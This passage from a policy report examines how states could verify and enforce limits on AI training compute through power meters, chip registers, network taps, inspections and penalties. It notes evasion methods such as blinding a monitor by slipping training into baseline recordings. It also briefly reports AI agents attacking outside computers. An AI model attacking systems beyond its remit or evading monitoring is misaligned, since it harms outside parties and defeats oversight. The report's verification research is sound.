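Judging a violation can take years, even when detection is good. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment site at Natanz. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, didn't formally find Iran in breach of its obligations until September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. An AI agreement could not rely on the Security Council to punish the United States or China, the states that matter most, because both can veto its decisions.

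### Fines inside one legal order

In the EU carbon market, a firm that hands over too few allowances pays a fine of €100, adjusted for inflation since 2013, for each missing one. It must also hand over the missing allowances the following year. A firm that is 1,000 allowances short when the price is €70 would have paid €70,000 to comply. Instead it pays more than €100,000 in fines and still has to buy the allowances. Because the fine comes on top of the allowances, a firm can never save money by paying it, however high the carbon price goes.

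National authorities collect the fines, and their courts can seize a firm's assets if it refuses to pay. The EU can also act against a government that fails to enforce the law. In 2005 its Court of Justice ordered France to pay €20 million for failing to stop its boats from landing undersized fish, plus about €58 million for every further six months the failure continued. Even with a shared court, this penalty came 14 years after the first ruling against France on the matter, in 1991.

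An energy allowance scheme could include a fine like the EU's, but requiring developers to make up the shortfall would achieve less than it does for carbon. Carbon dioxide causes harm as it accumulates over decades, so emitting a tonne less next year largely compensates for an extra tonne this year. But a developer that exceeds its electricity allowance this year, and has the excess deducted from next year's, still has the model it trained with the extra electricity.

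### Kyoto and Canada

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited the emissions of industrial countries from 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, with 30% added. If it emitted 100 million tonnes too much, it would lose 130 million from its next budget. It also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance and lost the right to sell allowances, but it paid no fine.

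The penalty was weak because each country had to agree to its next budget and could refuse. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. The government said that buying enough credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. In December 2011 it announced that Canada would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could apply the penalty. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but accepted no limits for the second period.

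Kyoto's compliance committee had more success correcting bad reporting. It suspended Greece in 2008 and Bulgaria in 2010 from emissions trading because of faults in their emissions inventories. Each country corrected the faults and regained its trading rights within about seven months. Suspension mattered to Bulgaria because it had a large surplus of allowances it wanted to sell. An AI agreement would similarly be easier to enforce if it gave members something they could lose, such as access to chips.

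### Trade measures in fisheries

Fishery commissions can't fine a state either, but their members can refuse to buy its fish. In 1996 ICCAT, the commission that manages Atlantic tuna, told its members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose boats were ignoring its rules. Japan was the main buyer, so the ban closed their main market. Panama joined the commission in 1998, and ICCAT lifted the ban on Panama's bluefin the next year. Honduras joined in 2001. Some boats changed flags, and ICCAT later had to ban tuna from other countries, such as Cambodia, Bolivia and Georgia.

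ICCAT has also punished a large fleet. In 2005, it cut Taiwan's bigeye tuna limit for the following year by about 70% after evidence that Taiwanese boats were misreporting where they had caught the fish. Taiwan then scrapped more than 100 boats. By contrast, Japan accepted its quota cut for the bluefin misreporting in a commission where it was both the main offender and the main customer. No other member there could threaten its market.

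The EU has a more general system. Under a regulation in force since 2010, the European Commission can give a "yellow card" to a country that fails to control illegal fishing. If the country does not improve, it gets a "red card", and EU members stop importing fish caught by its boats. The EU has warned more than 25 countries and banned imports from fewer than ten. Thailand got a yellow card in 2015. It then rewrote its fisheries law, put trackers on its larger boats and set up port inspections, and the EU withdrew the warning in 2019. Sri Lanka lost access to the EU market in early 2015 and regained it in mid-2016 after similar reforms.

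These cases show that governments changed their laws and controls, which is weaker evidence than a fall in illegal fishing would be. The reforms do not always last. Ghana and Panama each received a second yellow card after the EU withdrew the first. The EU has also given cards mainly to countries that need it more than it needs them. By 2025 it had not given one to China, which has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet.

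An AI agreement could probably put similar pressure on a small state that hosts data centres for foreign developers, because that state would depend on imported chips. Pressure between the United States and China would be much less one-sided.

### Who holds the meter

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how states could check each other's compliance. It covers inspection in detail but leaves most enforcement out of scope. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious work. Devices separate from the AI chips, such as power meters, would be the quickest to deploy, perhaps after several months of focused effort.

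Neither side can trust a meter that the other has had to itself. A meter supplied by the host state may read low, and one supplied by the verifier may contain a hidden transmitter. Taking turns to inspect it does not help, because whoever has it last can alter it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that rival states design such devices together, build them with older, simpler chips that both can examine, and test them in a shared facility. They also suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws.

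The host could also check a random sample of the meters for transmitters. For the 65 rack feeds at the 130 MW site, the verifier could deliver 130 identical meters, let the host take apart any 65 of them, and install the rest with both sides watching. If five of the 130 contained a transmitter, the host would have about a 3% chance of missing all five. The dismantled meters would have to be thrown away, but meters are cheap compared with AI chips.

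The verifier should own the meter and its seals after installation, as the IAEA does with many of the seals and cameras it uses at nuclear sites. The operator should not be able to choose or pay the people who maintain the meter, for the same reason that factories should not choose their auditors. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter as a cheap way to identify a chip, since its random pattern can be photographed but nobody can reproduce it. Glitter over a meter's screws would work the same way. The meter could also respond to a coded signal from the verifier every few seconds, so that disconnecting or replacing it would raise an alarm.

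### What power data gives away

Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, because the information an inspector needs to confirm compliance may also help a rival. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, partly because of fears that inspections would expose biotechnology companies' trade secrets.

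A detailed power record shows when a large job starts and stops, and a competitor could use it to work out how often a run crashed and roughly when to expect the new model. At a site that also does military work, a sudden rise in inference might show that an operation was under way. Harack and colleagues think data on the wider grid could expose undeclared data centres, but it would also show an enemy where the large loads are. If the verifier compares its own estimates with the host's records, the host may learn how good the verifier's spies are.

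Cryptography can reduce how much data the verifier has to see. The sealed on-site unit suggested earlier for storing fast readings could divide each hour's readings into windows and run each window through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. Every hour, it would send the verifier only these strings. The verifier can't work out the readings from the strings, but changing even one reading would produce a different string. Later, the verifier picks some windows at random, receives their readings and checks that they match the strings. Because each window has its own string, the operator can release that window's readings without releasing the rest of the hour's.

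The 100 random windows in the earlier sampling example would reveal only about 0.1% of a year's record but would almost certainly include part of a 29-day run. The strings prove that nobody changed the record after the meter made it, but not that the meter covered every cable.

A walk through a data centre reveals less than a fast meter does. Harack and colleagues point out that visitors mainly see the layout, machines and cables, which are what inspectors come to check. They advise states to keep AI hardware away from secret military equipment so that inspections are less likely to expose it.

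### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cover declared sites. For suspected secret sites, arms control treaties use challenge inspections, in which one state demands access to a place it names. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could abuse this right to look at places unrelated to the agreement. An AI agreement could limit each state to a few challenges a year and require some evidence first, such as a thermal image or an unexplained load on the grid. The host could cover screens and equipment unrelated to AI, but inspectors would need to be able to count racks, trace power cables and attach their own meters.

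The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-known rules of this kind. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors enter the country. It can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, and they have 84 hours to finish unless the host agrees to more. That adds up to 204 hours, or eight and a half days. No state had requested a challenge inspection, as the procedure is called, by 2025, nearly three decades after the treaty took effect, partly because a request amounts to a public accusation.

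Those rules would be too slow for AI. With 100,000 GB300s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes only nine days, so it could be almost over by the time the inspectors finished. The operator would also have five days to stop the job, erase its records and start something harmless. It could not easily remove 100,000 chips in that time, so inspectors might still prove that the site existed. That would be enough to establish a violation if undeclared sites are themselves illegal.

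### How fast a breach must come to light

Nuclear inspectors set their timetable by how long a state would need to turn material into a bomb. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. For AI, the equivalent is the time a site needs to complete a forbidden training run. A monthly electricity total would be just fast enough to catch a run on 100,000 H100s, but too slow for one on 100,000 GB300s. Even a weekly total might arrive when the GB300 run was three-quarters finished.

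Companies and armed forces would want a delay before handing over data. Harack and colleagues note that the party under inspection generally prefers this because old information is less sensitive. A month's delay would protect a company's plans quite well, but it would also let an illegal run finish. As a compromise, the sealed unit could send an alarm at once and keep the readings locked away for longer.

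Inspectors could also live beside the largest sites. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors living beside a site could visit it within an hour of an alarm.

The penalty would have to be nearly as quick, which is hard if states must vote on it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided a veto by making sanctions the default. If a participant complained, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that even an automatic penalty depends on other states to carry it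 out.

Harack and colleagues describe a penalty that needs no vote or fine. Hardware at the data centre encrypts everything that leaves it, using one key from the developer and one from the verifier, so the developer cannot take the finished model away until the verifier releases its key. A developer that broke the rules would have paid for a model it could not use elsewhere. Nobody has yet shown that the security this depends on can withstand a determined state, and the developer could still use the model on site unless the agreement restricted that.

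### Diplomacy in 2026

No government has publicly proposed a limit on the electricity used to train AI. The discussion in 2026 has been about "pacing", a loose term for slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up.

According to IFP, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a July letter to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter did not specify what a limit should apply to. IFP thinks the risks justify preparation, and recommends a fully verifiable data centre, prizes for verification technology and talks with China on how to use that technology. But it wants Congress to secure enough electricity for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and describes a recently proposed ban on AI data centres as draconian.

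In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was reacting partly to an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computers outside the company, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. His plan has three parts:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
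- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Anthropic's proposal to slow the AI race. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time.

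Two weeks later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) says the meeting produced few breakthroughs. It contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, with Xi, who said AI must develop under human control.

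A hotline can help with attribution. If an AI system attacked computers in China from an American data centre, US officials could quickly say whether the attack was an accident. But a hotline doesn't require either government to reduce anything, admit inspectors or accept a penalty.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomed the hotline and proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wanted the United States to keep its export controls on China while seeking China's cooperation. A fixed electricity cap could fit this position if it slowed progress without stopping it, but he does not propose one.

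### Whether a deal could last

Supporters of a US-China deal do not usually expect the two governments to trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, says a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. It adds that key groups may not take pacing seriously until Washington or Beijing makes it a priority.

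Fear could give governments some self-interest in complying. If both believe that a larger model might escape its developer's control, they have less to gain from cheating, because a secret training run endangers the state that carries it out. But the gain rises with every model the other side forgoes if they see AI mainly as a source of power over each other. The same meters and penalties could therefore be enough in the first case and far too weak in the second. Public opinion might also push governments towards restraint. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

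Other supporters would add economic pressure. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

That argument points to a problem specific to electricity limits, because equal megawatt-hours would not give each side equal computation. If export controls kept Chinese developers on H100s while American developers used GB300s, the same limit would allow the Americans more than twice as much training. China would presumably demand more electricity, better chips or a limit in FLOP. Offering chips in exchange for meters might be the most natural bargain, but it conflicts with Amodei's wish to keep the controls. The United States also could not take the chips back if China later expelled the inspectors.

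Recent trade history supports the sceptics. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, which is hopeful about cooperation on AI, describes how supply chains rerouted to avoid US tariffs. China, which controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earths, minerals used in magnets and electronics, also responded with restrictions on them. The tuna bans worked because Panama had no comparable way to hurt Japan. Before the summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) told readers in *AI Safety* to expect little agreement.

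US policy may also be too unsettled for China to believe US threats or promises. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, with a middle path more likely than either. China has little reason to fear the controls if the current administration might relax them. It also has little reason to accept inspectors in return for chips, because the next administration might withhold the chips.

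Any agreement would also need to plan for its collapse. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol with a year's notice and no penalty, and a year is enough for 100,000 H100s to complete 12 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. A withdrawal clause could require all the meters to stay in place during the notice period, but it could not force a government to obey. Harack and colleagues point out that a state leaving an agreement might seize whatever equipment is on its territory. Rivals would therefore care a great deal about how many chips each side had on its territory when the deal ended, even if most had been switched off.

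## Electricity compared with chips and computation as the limit

Rivals might prefer to limit chips, since they would care how many each side held if an agreement collapsed. They could also limit the total FLOP in a training run, or what the finished model can do in tests.

| Question | Electricity | Number of chips | FLOP in a run | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a verifier measure it without trusting the operator? | Yes, with its own meters on the racks | Yes, by counting chips at the factory and on site | Not directly, because it needs the operator's records and a way to check them | No, because it needs the real model and the developer's cooperation |
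| Does it help to find hidden sites? | Yes, above about 10 MW and if the utility cooperates | Yes, if a register shows that chips are missing | No | No |
| Does it keep its meaning as efficiency improves? | No | Better algorithms weaken it, and so do better chips unless it is set in H100-equivalents | Only better algorithms weaken it | Yes |
| What might it reveal? | When large jobs start and stop | How much computing capacity a state has, and where | Code, data and models, if the verifier re-runs work | What the model can do, including for the military |

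A limit on chips works much like a power cap, slowing training runs down without limiting their final size.

A FLOP limit applies to the training run itself, but no outside instrument counts FLOP. A treaty that sets one also has to say how to count operations in different number formats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would count either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer that switched to 8-bit training therefore couldn't perform more operations under this rule, whereas under an electricity limit it could perform up to twice as many.

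Capability is closest to what most supporters of a limit worry about. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit it, but chose FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities. Testing a finished model is also difficult. Scher and Thiergart point out that the tester must confirm that it has the right model, both sides must keep their secrets, and the tests must work. They think the science of such tests is at an early stage.

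### Thresholds in existing proposals

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a FLOP threshold: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last two columns show what a training run at the banned size would take on the 100,000 H100s at the 130 MW site.

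| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above | Ban above | Time to reach the ban | Energy before cooling (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 0.9 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 9 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 292 days | 910 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 292 days | 910 |

Electricity readings are much more useful for enforcing a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP than one at 10²⁴. The larger run would use most of the site's annual electricity. The smaller one would use about 910 MWh, roughly 1% of the site's monthly use, so an ordinary meter error could hide it.

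Scher and colleagues set their ban slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. They wanted a margin of safety because they expect algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year. For the same reason, they would restrict research into better algorithms, a restriction they acknowledge is controversial. They also set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

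Their draft also requires monitoring of any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. By their estimate, 16 H100s running efficiently in an 8-bit format would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Chips in different buildings count as one group if the links between them are fast enough or if they work on the same job. A group of 16 H100s would not stand out in electricity records, so the only realistic way to enforce the threshold is to know where the chips went when they left the factory.

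### Why most proposals start from chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could track every new chip through this supply chain, and that governments could stop production if tracking failed. Electricity, by contrast, comes from many thousands of power stations, including any that a data centre builds for itself.

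Chips are also easier to check after the fact. Inspectors who miss a chip this year may still find it next year and identify it by its serial number, whereas electricity is gone once used. Few buyers other than AI companies need tens of thousands of AI chips, but almost everything uses electricity, so a large unexplained chip order is much more suspicious than a large unexplained electrical load.

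Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can split a training run among many sites. A chip register would still work if they did so, though it would not cover ordinary consumer chips.

### How many chips have a known owner

Nobody has such a register yet. The best public substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates ownership from chip makers' revenue, company statements and analysts' reports. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its figures for computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents:

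| | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Total | 20.2 |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 |

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would fill ten sites of 130 MW. The missing chips are very unlikely to be in one place, but a million is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

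Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter of the world total. A verifier could therefore cover most declared capacity by dealing with these five companies.

Data on who owns chips do not show where the chips are. Epoch AI had located the data centres for only about 15% of the total, though it was looking just for large ones. Its figures also leave smuggled chips out of China's share. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI presumably counts many of these under other owners, so even some of the 15.7 million may not be where their listed owners say they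 are.

Chips could report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. An operator can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther from the server. According to Scher and Thiergart, the weak point is the key, since someone who extracted it could move the chip and have another device answer in its place.

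A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have some way of showing whether they have been diverted. Industry lobbyists called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill would accept periodic audits, which a smuggler could prepare for, instead of random ones. The bill also covers only chips abroad, and China would be very unlikely to accept a register that left out every chip in the United States.

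### Checks that can work beside a meter

A chip register records where chips are but not what they are used for. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check an agreement by itself, and power meters belong to one of these layers.

| Layer | What it adds to a power reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A signed record of the code and model that ran | Both sides must trust the chip, and older chips may need replacing |
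| Network taps | Which data moved between chips or left the site | The analysis of the data is unfinished |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running work | Evidence that the declared work really took place | Needs secure computers for the re-runs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Knowledge of hidden sites and false records | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
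| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from places that inspectors cannot enter | Hard to share or prove to others |

The last three layers need little new technology, so states could start on them soonest. Baker and colleagues warn that operators could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

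A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, inspectors could add taps to any existing AI data centre, either at its external connection or between the machines inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record the time and a hash, the short string described earlier, for everything entering or leaving a site. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for all that traffic. This would make it hard to take a secretly trained model out of the building, because a terabyte file would match no declared job. Taps at several sites could also reveal that the sites were training one model together, which power readings cannot do.

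A verifier can check the operator's declaration by re-running a sample of the declared work. If the operator declared that a server was answering questions with a certain model, running that model on the same questions should produce the same answers, apart from small variations that the verifier has to allow for.

Developers will not want a rival's computer to handle their models. Harack and colleagues propose a special data centre that both sides have verified, while Scher and Thiergart say shared trusted computers would be hard to achieve. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes avoiding this problem by running the checks in a room with no outside connection. The powerful chips that repeat the work do not have to be trustworthy, because they cannot send anything out. The only parts that have to be secure are a few simple devices that compare the results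 and control what information leaves.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as currently deployable, though inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The most demanding kind of audit, which includes taking sample hardware apart and monitoring continuously for active deception, is not yet feasible.

### The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing

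Two companies are building parts of this. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory so that nothing undeclared stays there. The paper gives three examples of claims that such a system might check: that a group of chips is doing only inference, that it is running a model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is using agreed code and data.

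The pilot in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* uses two servers with eight H100s each, in a government-funded research institute that runs real work on its machines. The system checks where the servers are, which jobs they run and which model they have loaded. It compares signed power readings and network data with the jobs the operator has declared.

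The institute's own security team attacks the system, and Lucid cannot see the attack plan in advance. The attacks include faking power readings, sending data by hidden routes and tampering with the hardware. The results will be public even if the system fails. This test should be much more informative than a demonstration with an honest operator, because a treaty verifier would face a state that wanted to cheat.

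One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power to within 10%. That would be accurate enough to expose a crude false declaration, but at the 130 MW site, 10% corresponds to the work of 10,000 chips. Lucid says that its system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also reports that, in Amodo's assessment of the wider field, the security of re-running servers and the installation of network taps were not on track, and tests of re-running against determined attackers had not started.

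### A combined regime for one site

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP but allows inference and smaller runs. The operator has declared the 130 MW site, which has 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers. The following arrangement shows how the parts could work together, though no proposal sets out exactly this one.

To register its chips, the operator lists the model, serial number, rack and network links of each one. Scher and colleagues propose that states update such a register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had witnessed its destruction. Inspectors could check the list by examining 300 servers at random, which would give them a 95% chance of noticing if 1% of the servers were missing. The 1,000 chips in the missing servers would take almost ten months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so inspectors would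 have time to repeat the check.

The verifier installs its own meters on all 65 cables that feed the racks, on the grid connection and on any generators. It also places network taps on every link to the outside, and ideally between groups of racks. A sealed unit on the site stores the detailed records. The verifier clamps current probes onto a sample of chips after recording what their permitted work looks like. Inspectors have to supervise those recordings closely, because Kimpson found that slipping a little training into them can blind the monitor, even though it still detects ordinary training in a test.

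The operator logs which job runs on each server and sends the verifier a hash of the log every day. It also keeps the code and data needed to repeat each job. Any training run that might approach the limit needs approval beforehand.

In a random check, the verifier picks some server-hours (one server working for one hour) and repeats the work in the isolated room. A year at this site contains about 110 million server-hours, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take up about 880,000 of them, or 0.8%. A random sample of 370 would have a 95% chance of including part of that run, and a single server could repeat the whole sample in 16 days, so the checks take little computing. The hard parts are storing the data securely and repeating one server's share of a job that ran on thousands. To repeat that share, the verifier needs a record of what the server received from the others, which requires taps inside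 the site. Re-running reduces how much computation could be hidden, but small amounts of hidden work alongside the declared jobs could still escape detection.

**Alarms.** Any of these would trigger an immediate check:

- The meters show the rhythm of training on racks that the operator declared for inference.
- The racks use more energy than the declared jobs could have needed.
- Some network traffic matches no declared job.
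- A meter, tap or seal stops responding.
- A member of staff reports undeclared work.

The verifier then asks the operator for the records of the servers and hours in question and repeats the recorded computation. If the results match and the records explain the alarm, nothing further happens. If the results don't match, or the operator cannot produce the records, inspectors visit the same day and can order the job to stop.

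If the agreement requires the site to close, inspectors open the switches that feed the racks, disconnect the batteries and generators, and seal everything. The rack meters, which have their own power supply, should then read almost zero. Even if inspectors allowed a total of 100 kW, that would run only about 77 H100s, which would need ten years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The cooling water should also stop warming as it passes through the building. Inspectors would still have to count the chips regularly, because someone could move them to another site.

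| Part of the regime | Status in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and inspecting the site | Exists | A right of entry and enough inspectors |
| Disconnecting racks and confirming zero power | Exists | A tested procedure between rival states |
| Meters on the rack feeds | Exists | A version that rivals have examined together |
| Whistleblower programmes | Exists in other fields | Evidence that they work against a state's own secret project |
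| Network taps and re-running work | In pilot on one rack | Tests against determined attackers |
| Comparing power readings with declared jobs | In pilot on 16 chips | A way to expand it to a large site |
| Current probes on individual chips | Tested on one chip in a laboratory | Tests with many models and changing demand |
| Recognising training from a site's power | Simulated only | Recordings from real sites |
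| An international chip register | Untested | An agreement to create one |
| An isolated room for checking secret work | Untested | A working example that both sides accept |

Most of the parts still in pilot or untested are meant to let inference continue while preventing large training runs. An agreement that switched chips off could rely mainly on counting, metering and disconnecting them, but it would also shut down services people use every day.
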